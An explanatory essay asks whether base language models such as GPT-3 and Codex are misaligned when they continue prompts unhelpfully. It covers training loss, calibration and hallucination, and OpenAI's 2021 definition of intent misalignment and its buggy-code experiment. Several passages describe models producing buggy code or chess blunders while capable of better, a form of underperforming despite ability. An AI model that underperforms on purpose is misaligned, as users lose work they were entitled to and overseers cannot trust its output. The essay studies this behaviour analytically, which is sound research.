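# Is an unhelpful base model misaligned, or is it predicting text correctly?

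## What base models do, and what it means to call one misaligned

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it produces a likely continuation. It often gives people worse text than it could produce. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's base model GPT-3 further trained to carry out requests. OpenAI showed both models' replies to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 returned four more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back for everyone to see.

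Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. OpenAI's announcement went further, saying that models like GPT-3 "aren't aligned with their users" because they learn to predict the next word of internet text, not to do safely what a user wants. OpenAI researchers had already called the code-writing model Codex misaligned in 2021, using a formal definition. The dispute is over whether "misaligned" fits a system that continued its prompt much as its training would lead one to expect.

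### How a base model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model computes a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

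The scores come from pretraining. The training procedure takes an existing passage, runs the model at each position, and looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if it is "that". The procedure then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over an enormous corpus, most of it from the web. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the next token in the corpus. The formula doesn't refer to a reader, a request, or a use for the text.

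To generate text, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding) gives generic, repetitive prose that is the same every time. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling) gives variety, but it occasionally picks an odd token, because the many rare tokens have a significant combined probability. The usual compromise is to divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 100 brings all four words to about 0.25.

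An assistant treats the prompt, which is the text a person types, as a message, but a base model treats it as the beginning of a document, and the same words can begin many documents. A line starting with "Explain" might come from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is quite likely to be another of the same kind. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that pretrained models may respond to a question with more questions because their training data may contain lists of questions. Once the model has produced a second "Explain" line, it predicts from that line too, so a third becomes even more likely. This explanation of the moon-landing reply is a guess, though a plausible one, and Leike makes much the same point in his remark about a random webpage.

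*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, gives two more examples of this habit. The researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it returned three more story requests, also in French. They also gave it a short piece of code and asked what a list named C was for. GPT-3 produced four options labelled A to D, as in an exam, and did not choose among them. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour (though they did not pick among the outputs), so the examples are poor evidence of how common it was. The paper does report that GPT-3 answered the code question roughly half the time when given the same prompt.

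People who work with base models therefore learn to write the beginning of the document they want. The 2025 paper on reinforcement learning contrasts "Write me a 1000 word essay on..." with "This is a 1000 word essay on...", which suits a base model better. Jurafsky and Martin put "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, which makes "Charles" a likely next token, followed by "Darwin". Few-shot prompting places a few worked examples before the real task. All of these methods change only the text that the model continues and leave its weights unchanged.

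### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Instruction tuning removes most of the need for such tricks. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of training that follow pretraining. In one, which they call "instruction tuning", the model continues to predict tokens, but on a collection of instructions paired with good responses. In the other, which they call "alignment", people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the one they chose. "Instruction tuning" is also used more loosely for both stages, which is convenient when comparing a tuned model with a base model.

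To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted. Contractors then ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's outputs. The contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the preference was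 not limited to the people whose tastes had shaped the model.

A base model can do better than its instruction-tuned version on some tasks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3, a family of models in several sizes, on two small tests of whether a model chooses a word that suits what comes later. The base models did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". The tuned models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that involved arithmetic. The base models could still do the arithmetic, since they produced the correct number even after the wrong verb. The paper attributes the difference mostly to data, because the "a"/"an" test resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning focuses on mathematics.

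### Who meets base models in 2026

Before InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's programming interface, customers could see GPT-3's behaviour directly. People who use chat products now are unlikely to see anything like it. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, shows outputs from the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a freely downloadable model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. The outputs were produced in April 2026 on a consumer graphics card, which required bypassing the usual chat interfaces because they suppress this sort of output. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I", the base model continued it as a homework-help website, with user numbers and timestamps. The page comments that the base model "isn't broken" and is doing exactly what it was trained to do. Four years earlier, OpenAI had described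 nearly the same behaviour as a lack of alignment.

Some people still download the open weights of base models for teaching, out of curiosity, or because they want a text generator without an assistant's manner. Researchers also use base models, often comparing one with its tuned successor to find out which stage of training a behaviour comes from. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for models' tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, using the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In one part of the mechanism, the ten strongest components in the tuned model had on average more than twice the effect of the same components in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). The base model has no chat format, so the researchers gave it a plain text that broke off at "The answer is (". *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They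 Can Describe* (2026) reports that base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions", meaning instructions without examples, and its experimenters put three worked questions and answers before the real one.

Developers of assistants are the remaining group, and through their work base models matter to far more people than ever see one. In the three-stage recipe in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, every assistant begins as a base model. The later stages of training start from the kind of behaviour GPT-3 showed in 2022, whatever one calls it.

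### Two senses of "aligned"

Whether the moon-landing reply counts as aligned depends on which meaning of "aligned" is used. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, first presents the alignment problem as how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". It then describes Paul Christiano's 2018 division of this problem into intent alignment and competence. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants, and competent if it is able to succeed at what it tries to do.

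A system can fail without being misaligned in intent. An assistant who mishears a date and books the wrong train was still trying to do what the employer wanted. Better hearing would make the assistant more useful, but no better aligned. Kenton and colleagues think the distinction matters because an intent-aligned system fails by mistake rather than out of malice, which might rule out the most damaging kinds of behaviour.

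Outcome alignment is a wider sense of the word, on which a system is aligned if running it leads to good results.

It is hard to apply intent alignment to GPT-3 because doing so means saying what GPT-3 was trying to do. Kenton and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to express "trying" mathematically, that asking the system would not settle the matter, and that it is unclear whether systems of that time had intentions at all. In discussing a related problem, they mention a possible way around this, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as pursuing an objective whenever doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour, without asking where inside the system the objective sits. On that approach, GPT-3 looks like a system trying to produce likely text. Someone who doubts that the stance tells us anything about a text predictor will say instead that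 GPT-3 was not trying to do anything, whether to help or to do something else.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe both large language models and their training objective as misaligned. Their abstract says that the models "are not aligned with their users". A page later, they call the language modeling objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a webpage differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. An objective is a formula that people chose and does not try to do anything, so calling it misaligned criticizes the choice, at least for this use. Wood-Thomas (2022) distinguishes the model from its objective more carefully in *AI Alignment and LLMs*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, by calling GPT-3's training as a sophisticated autocomplete "a baseline source of misalignment". One can accept that the objective was wrong for the job and still doubt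 that the model that learned it is misaligned.

### Whose wishes count

Every one of these definitions has a blank in it. "What a human wants" needs a human, and "good results" have to be good for someone. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the target should be an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. For a language model three parties matter most: the trainer who makes it, the deployer who builds it into a product, and the user who types the prompt. (Ouyang and colleagues add the wider public, whom the product may affect.)

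These parties can want different things even from a well-behaved assistant. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business customer that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Their training data drew on contractors who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. They conclude that no one can train a system to suit everyone's preferences, and they claim only to have aligned theirs to a specific group for a specific application.

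The parties' wishes can differ more sharply with a base model. If the trainer wanted a good predictor of web text, a list of similar requests may be just what the trainer was after. A deployer who sells a tool for drafting school worksheets might be pleased with it too, but one who sells a tutor for children would not. The parent who typed the prompt wanted a few sentences about the moon and did not get them. Even the trainer's wishes are not entirely clear, since a company may want a good predictor only as a step towards a useful product. Some of the disagreement about base models may come from people having different parties in mind when they call a model misaligned, rather than from disagreement about what the models do.

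Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether base models are misaligned with respect to any of these parties, in any useful sense of the word. The second is whether calling them misaligned did harm. Critics who would reserve the word for AI systems with dangerous goals fear that it did. The third is whether the gap between what a base model gives a user and what it could have given teaches us anything about worse failures in more capable systems. Deciding whether the word is apt doesn't settle this third question, since the failure could be well worth studying even if "misaligned" is a poor word for it.

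## What it takes to match the training distribution

The claim that GPT-3 was only predicting text means that it matched its training distribution: the probabilities it gave to possible continuations agreed with those the continuations have in its training data. If it answered a request with a list of essay topics, that was not a mistake, provided such lists follow similar lines in the data about as often as GPT-3 produced them. But base models also produce bad text for other reasons, and this defence doesn't automatically cover those cases.

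### The training loss and its minimum

Averaged over a body of text, the loss used in pretraining goes by the name of cross-entropy. Call the data's distribution p and the model's q. The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the sum of −p(x) log q(x) over every possible continuation x. It splits into two parts, as Ahmed and Singh (2026) set out in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*:

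H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the sum of −p(x) log p(x). Even a perfect predictor would incur this much loss, because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name follows "Dear". KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]. It measures the extra loss from using q when the data follow p.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note that the entropy depends only on the data, and that the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the data distribution p and the model's distribution q are the same. The claim about the divergence follows from the fact that ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t to q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the data shows that minus the divergence is at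 most the sum of q(x) − p(x), which cannot exceed zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Training can change only q, so the loss is lowest when q = p.

Suppose that 20 percent of the functions in a collection of code contain a bug, and that nothing in the surrounding text shows which. A model that gives a bug a probability of 20 percent has a loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms) in predicting whether a function has one. This is the lowest possible loss, equal to the entropy of the data. At a probability of 5 percent the loss is 0.64, and at 1 percent it is 0.93. The model that gives bugs a 1 percent probability writes the best code but has the highest loss, because a fifth of the functions do contain a bug.

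Nobody can compute H(p) directly for natural language. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimates it as the level where the loss would flatten with unlimited data and computing power, and treats the loss above that level as approximately the KL divergence. So any figure for how far a real model is from matching its data depends on an extrapolation.

All these quantities depend on the preceding text. On average, more context never raises the entropy of the next token, but a model needs enough training data to learn to use distant context. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how much. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and a sample of P tokens contains chance correlations of about 1/√P, so a model can't reliably detect correlations weaker than that. The usable context therefore grows with the amount of data. Their predictions fitted small models trained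 on synthetic children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. If large models behave the same way, more data lets them use more of the preceding document, including whatever it reveals about the writer.

### Predicting the text by inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both, contradictions included. Each article had one author and no label giving the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article, with 98 percent accuracy. The articles that the network generated fell into the three types in roughly equal numbers. They contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's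 articles did, but most were internally consistent.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of 16 million real online chess games. The records gave the moves but not the players' ratings. A classifier trained on the model's internal state distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the same test on an untrained network. Knowing the players' skill helps predict their next moves, including their mistakes.

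In a made-up corpus of code, careful authors write 80 percent of the files and put a bug in 10 percent of their functions. Careless authors write the other 20 percent and put a bug in 60 percent of theirs. With no context, the chance that a function has a bug is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20 percent.

Suppose the file already contains three buggy functions. A careful author writes three in a row with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and a careless one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Multiplying by each group's share of the files gives 0.0008 and 0.0432, so about 98 percent of the files that begin this way come from careless authors. The chance of a bug in the next function is then about 59 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

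| Text before the next function | Chance that the author is careless | Predicted bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Three clean functions | 2% | 11% |
| Three buggy functions | 98% | 59% |
| Three buggy functions and a request for correct code | 95% | 57% |

The last row assumes that a careful author is three times as likely as a careless one to write a comment requesting correct code. The comment barely lowers the rate, because the three bugs already put the odds at 54 to 1 in favour of a careless author. To bring the rate back down to 20 percent, a careful author would have to be 216 times as likely to write the comment. The factor of three is arbitrary. In a real corpus, such a comment might be much stronger evidence of care, or weaker evidence if people mostly write it above code that keeps failing.

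A weaker model that cannot tell buggy functions from clean ones predicts a 20 percent chance that the next function is buggy, whatever the file. After three buggy functions, its loss on the next one is 1.04, against 0.68 for the model that predicts 59 percent. A model that always wrote like a careful author would have a loss of 1.40. In this file, then, the better a model predicts, the worse the code it writes. The stronger model also has a capable-but-unhelpful gap, since it writes a clean function 89 percent of the time after clean code but only 41 percent of the time after buggy code. The weaker model shows no difference. OpenAI's researchers reported a similar pattern in Codex in 2021.

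The chess model Maia-2 imitates poor play while carrying the information needed for better play. It predicts the move that a human player of a given rating would make, and its training target includes blunders. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. They trained classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the model's internal states. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 96 percent and barely changed with the rating. Retraining only Maia-2's final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

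The 82.8 percent figure is weak evidence of how well Maia-2 plays in general, because the retraining used best moves as its targets and the researchers had chosen positions that Maia-2 gets right at high ratings. But the result does make it hard to attribute the blunders to missing information about the board.

The evidence for code is less direct. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that, when completing code prone to bugs, language models produced correct and buggy completions about equally often, and 44.44 percent of their bugs were identical to historical bugs that programmers had later fixed. We would expect exact copies of old bugs from a model that reproduces its training data. The even split is weaker evidence, because we would need to know how often each version appears in the training data to tell whether the models matched it.

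### How closely base models match their data

Most of the evidence concerns calibration, which is easier to measure than the full distribution. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days they gave a 70 percent chance of rain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why pretraining should produce a calibrated model. They consider all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and define δ as the difference between the total probability the model gives those outputs and the share of real text that falls among them. If δ is not zero, multiplying those probabilities by some constant (and rescaling the rest) would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should already have made it by the end of training. As evidence, they reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on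 multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the result might not carry over to answers in ordinary language. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using four sets of questions and models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They measured the model's confidence as the largest group's share of the answers. For base models answering in a word or a sentence, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was unreliable in instruction-tuned models and in base models that reasoned step by step before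 answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar explanation to that of Kalai's group. If a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent, shifting some probability away from its most likely answer would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. Their account requires that the model can predict what kind of answer it will give before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning makes that harder, which fits the poor calibration they found when models reasoned this way. They have proved only parts of this argument, but the experiments are consistent with it.

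Calibration is much weaker than distribution matching. The weak model in the bug example predicts 20 percent for every function, and 20 percent of the functions do contain bugs, so it is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions are wrong for nearly every individual file. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a model that gives every possible text an equal probability, which has a δ of zero even though it has learned nothing about the language. The calibration results do show that base models have little consistent bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence on short answers. That counts against the idea that a base model's bad outputs come from a general distortion in its probabilities.

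Another check is to compare the average entropy of a model's predictions with its cross-entropy loss. The two should be equal if the model has converged on its training data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that they track each other across several sizes of OLMo 2, a family of openly released models. Both are averages over a lot of text, so errors in particular contexts could cancel out.

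Matching the training distribution may also be harder over long outputs, because a generating model continues its own text rather than a person's. Ahmed and Singh bound how far a model's uncertainty about its own text can drift from its uncertainty about real text. The bound grows with length until it guarantees nothing useful, even for a model with a very small average error per token. This is the worst case, and actual models may do much better. But a good score on predicting the next token of a human document doesn't establish that a thousand generated tokens resemble a human document.

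### False statements

A base model that repeats a popular misconception may be matching its data exactly. Kalai and colleagues classify such cases as "garbage in, garbage out". Their main result concerns falsehoods that were never in the data, and holds even if every training document is true.

The argument compares writing with sorting. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors, in which the model's own probabilities serve to sort one from the other: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above a threshold. Then

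rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is small, and δ is also small in a calibrated model. A calibrated model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones.

Sorting fails when a fact follows no pattern and the data hardly mention it. For example, a person's name and job don't reveal their date of birth. The proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many more facts the data missed altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models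 Must Hallucinate*. They found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear repeatedly, such as the titles of publications, or about systematic subjects like arithmetic.

Some errors come from a model that is not good enough. Kalai and colleagues use the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it can't use the first word of either sentence. If the two openings are equally common, it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, even though the data contain the right answer. The weak model in the bug example fails in much the same way, but its failure happens to produce better code after a buggy opening.

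A model that invents someone's birthday has made a prediction error. In error-free data the person has one birthday, so a model that spreads its probability over many dates has diverged from p, even if that spread is the best guess available from the training data. The confident tone may still match p, because people who write about someone's birthday usually state a date and seldom write that they don't know it.

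### Loops and sampling methods

The method of picking tokens from a model's distribution can introduce faults that the distribution does not have. Ahmed and Singh illustrate this with a coin that comes up heads 70 percent of the time. The single most likely sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, but its probability is only about 0.08 percent, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for more than 53 percent. A model with perfect probabilities for this coin would write "heads" forever under greedy decoding.

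Temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. If the choice between a clean and a buggy function came down to one token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the 59 percent bug rate to 68 percent and lower the 20 percent rate to 6 percent. Greedy decoding would move them to 100 percent and zero. A low temperature can therefore make a model look better or worse than its predictions.

Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase again and again, are hard to trace to a single cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that loops persist once they begin, especially under greedy decoding, and that training corpora contain large amounts of repetitive text. A model may have learned to repeat from that text and then fall back on repetition when it is uncertain what comes next.

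*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two competing kinds of explanation for repetitive model output. One attributes it to repetition in the training data, and is supported by experiments in which researchers trained models on more and less repetitive text. The other attributes it to components of the trained network that copy earlier tokens. Experiments have not yet decided between them, partly because researchers had to train their own models for the causal studies and so covered only a few.

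Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often loop at low temperature. In a synthetic task, they showed that when a step that makes progress is hard to learn and a circular step is easy, the model gives the circular step too much probability. Raising the temperature reduced the looping but didn't correct this error, so the outputs were still much longer than necessary. Reasoning models have had training that base models lack, so how often they loop doesn't show how often base models do, but the same mechanism could operate in both. Where it does, the loop is a prediction error that low temperature makes worse.

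### Prompts with no frequency to match

The cross-entropy is an average over contexts that occur in the data, so it doesn't determine what a model should do with a context that never occurs. Strictly speaking, that includes almost every long prompt. As Cagnetta and colleagues point out, the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could estimate the probabilities by counting. People who speak of the right distribution for a particular prompt mean something like what writers would have put next if they had begun that way.

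When a prompt resembles thousands of real documents, any sensible way of extrapolating from the training data gives about the same answer, so the choice of method is harmless. Different methods can give different answers for a strange prompt, and the network's design and training determine which method the model follows.

Karvonen's chess experiments show how training data can fail to settle what a model should predict. From the normal starting position, the larger of his two models won 69.6 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. When games began with 20 random moves, it won 16.7 percent. Karvonen then added a vector representing high skill to the model's internal state, and its win rate in these games rose to 43.2 percent. The model could therefore play better from such positions, so part of the drop was not a robustness failure. Karvonen suggests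 that the model may have been predicting the moves of weak players, a reasonable inference from a senseless opening. But people hardly ever play 20 random moves and then start trying, so the training data contain almost no evidence of how such games continue. A model that treated the opening as an accident and then played well would have fitted the training games just as closely.

### Which unhelpful outputs the defence covers

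Someone who excuses an output as distribution matching is claiming that human documents with the same beginning continue that way about as often as the model does. This claim is about rates, so a single sample can't establish or refute it. GPT-3 answered the question about the list named C roughly half the time and otherwise produced things like exam options, as one would expect if similar text on the web is divided between answers and exam papers. Nobody seems to have checked whether it is divided in that proportion.

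The defence is strongest for bugs that follow bugs and for popular misconceptions, where the bad continuation is common in the data and the context makes it likely. The moon-landing list probably belongs here too. For an invented birthday, the defence justifies the confident form of the answer but not the date. It justifies a loop only if real documents of that kind loop as often, which is plausible for a page of boilerplate but hard to believe for an essay. If the output came from greedy decoding or a low temperature, one would first have to sample again at a temperature of 1 to find out how likely the output was under the model.

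The correct continuation of a bare instruction from a user is harder to determine. Web pages contain many questions followed by answers, but far fewer detailed requests for custom work followed by the finished work. The more specific the request, the less the training data determines what should come next, and the more a poor reply reflects how the model happened to generalise.

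## The 2021 definition of misalignment and the buggy-code experiment

Codex was a family of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, that OpenAI made by training GPT models further on public code from GitHub. Codex was still trained to predict the next token, so it continued programs much as GPT-3 continued web pages. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the models in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and reported what they called an alignment failure. When a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to suggest code that looked good but was wrong, even though it could write better code.

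### The definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* informally defines a system as misaligned if people want it to do some task X, and it is "capable" of doing X but "chooses" not to. A system that fails at X because it lacks the ability is only incompetent.

Chen and colleagues started from the same notion of intent alignment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, and thought it unclear to what extent a model like Codex has an intent, or what that intent would be. Given its training, though, they found it more natural to describe Codex as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user. They therefore predicted that Codex would complete confused code with confused code, insecure code with insecure code, and biased code with biased code, even if it could write better code. They also expected it to introduce such flaws at some rate even after fairly good prompts.

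To test any of this, they needed a definition that did not require anyone to read a model's intentions. Theirs starts with ability. A model counts as capable of a task X if either of these holds:

- Someone can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used, by editing the network directly ("model surgery"), or by some other technique that draws on latent capabilities and doesn't add new ones.
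- Some other task Y requires the model to do X, and the model is capable of Y.

A model is then intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of

- (a) outputting A instead, and
- (b) distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

These are all sufficient conditions. A model that meets (a) and (b) is misaligned, but one that doesn't might be misaligned too, and failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. The test can show that a model is misaligned, but not that it is aligned. Chen and colleagues wrote that no satisfactory formalization of alignment existed yet, and added in a footnote that theirs has "various problems and subtleties, which this margin is too small to contain".

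Neither (a) nor (b) mentions intention. The reasoning seems to be that if a model could have produced the better output and could have recognized that the user wanted it, then inability doesn't explain the worse output, so the model appears not to have tried.

The definition also stipulates that the user's wishes are the ones that count. GPT-3 probably counts as misaligned under it in the moon-landing case, since the same model would very likely have given an explanation if prompted better.

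### The experiment

The experiment used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. Each problem has a docstring that describes what a function should do, a reference solution, and tests for checking whether code works.

The researchers wrote one subtly buggy solution for each of the first 30 problems in alphabetical order. Then they built prompts for all 158 problems. Some prompts began with three other problems, drawn at random from the 30, with either correct solutions or buggy ones, and others had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The researchers sampled completions at a temperature of 0.2 and ran the tests on them.

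The paper includes a sample of the buggy prompts. One function should return the planets between two given planets. It works if the first planet is closer to the sun but otherwise returns nothing, so it fails an example in its own docstring. Another function should sort the letters of each word, but it splits the text at underscores instead of spaces.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap increased with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also wrote significantly worse code with no examples than with correct ones.

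Chen and colleagues plotted these results but did not state the pass rates in the text. The data released with the paper, OpenAI's *code-align-evals-data* (2021), contains the problems and the buggy solutions but no model results. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to state.

The gap could widen with model size simply because larger models solve more problems. On the ordinary version of HumanEval, Chen and colleagues report that a Codex model with 12 million parameters solved 2.0 percent of the problems in one attempt, while one with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8 percent. If buggy examples reduced every model's correct answers by a quarter, the gap would be 0.5 percentage points for the smallest model and 7.2 points for the largest. The paper's statement that the gap increases therefore doesn't show whether larger models are proportionally more sensitive to bugs.

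The low temperature may also have enlarged the gap. In the made-up corpus of careful and careless authors, the predicted bug rates were 59 percent after buggy functions and 11 percent after clean ones. If a single token determined whether the code had a bug, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 would change those rates to 86 percent and almost zero. Real bugs depend on more than one token, so the distortion in the Codex experiment was probably smaller, but the pass rates at 0.2 do not directly measure the model's own distribution.

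### From the results to "misaligned"

The definition applies only if three things are true, and the evidence for them is uneven. Chen and colleagues assume that the user prefers working code, which is reasonable. They infer condition (a), that Codex was capable of writing code with fewer bugs, from the results, because it did so when its prompt contained good code.

They did not test condition (b). They had told the model to write correct code, and they "assume the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction". That assumption is safe, because the instruction was the same sentence every time and a far simpler program than Codex could learn to detect it. But detecting a sentence is not the same as telling what a user wants. Almost nobody who asks for code wants it to contain bugs (a teacher preparing a debugging exercise might), so it isn't obvious what a model would have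 to do to show that it can tell users who want bugs from users who don't.

OpenAI released two other sets of tasks that are more relevant here. In one, the model has to print the line of a function that contains a bug. The other tests whether the model follows instructions to write particular code. Chen and colleagues give no results for either. Their case would have been more persuasive if they had shown that Codex could point to the bug in an example and then wrote the same sort of bug itself.

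### Objections to the wording

The definition leaves open what kind of thing A and B are. Suppose they are two specific programs of a hundred lines each. Condition (a) then requires that the model can produce exactly program A, and condition (b) requires that it can recognise when a user wants A rather than B. Hardly anyone could establish either, so the definition would almost never apply.

Suppose instead that A and B are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code". The definition is then easy to apply, but it classifies too many models as misaligned. People prefer working code, other things being equal, but they also want code that is short, clear, fast and free of profanity. A model that wrote slow, readable code when it could have written fast code may have struck the balance its user wanted, so failing to provide one desired property doesn't make a model misaligned. To establish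 misalignment, one would have to show that the model could have done better overall, by the user's weighting of these properties, and that it understood the weighting well enough to act on it.

The obvious fix is to define A as the answer the user would like best and B as any worse answer. This is logically sound, but few people could say which of all possible programs they would like best, let alone prove that a model can identify it. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to stick to particular properties and leave "other things being equal" unstated. This seems harmless in the Codex experiment, because code that fails its tests seldom offers something the user wanted more than correctness. The objection is stronger where people disagree about what they want, such as how long or cautious an answer should be, or what tone it should take.

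Another advantage of properties is that they recur across cases in a way that particular programs do not. Condition (b) is only meaningful over many cases, because a model that guessed at random whether the user wanted working code would be right about half the time, and an experimenter could pick out the successes.

The second route, inferring capability from performance on another task, has a different problem. A model that can reliably predict whether a function will pass its tests might still be unable to find the bug. It could be judging from the overall style of the code, or working out something that implies where the bug is without ever representing the bug's position separately. From the outside, we can conclude only that the model has enough information to find the bug. If it could find the bug as a separate step, a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning ought to bring that out,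 and then the first route would have been enough.

The reply is that the second route does need some assumptions about the inside of the model, but is worth keeping anyway. A model might use a piece of knowledge when it plans and still be unable to report it, however anyone prompts or trains it, because the part of the network that has the knowledge is not connected to the part that produces the answer. People also have many skills they can't explain, such as judging the path of a ball in order to catch it. Knowledge of this kind matters as much as any other if the worry is that a system might use what it knows against its users. Finding it would take some analysis of the network's internals, such as the use of classifiers to read chess concepts out of Maia-2. The claim that Codex is misaligned does not depend on this reply, since Chen and colleagues used only the first route.

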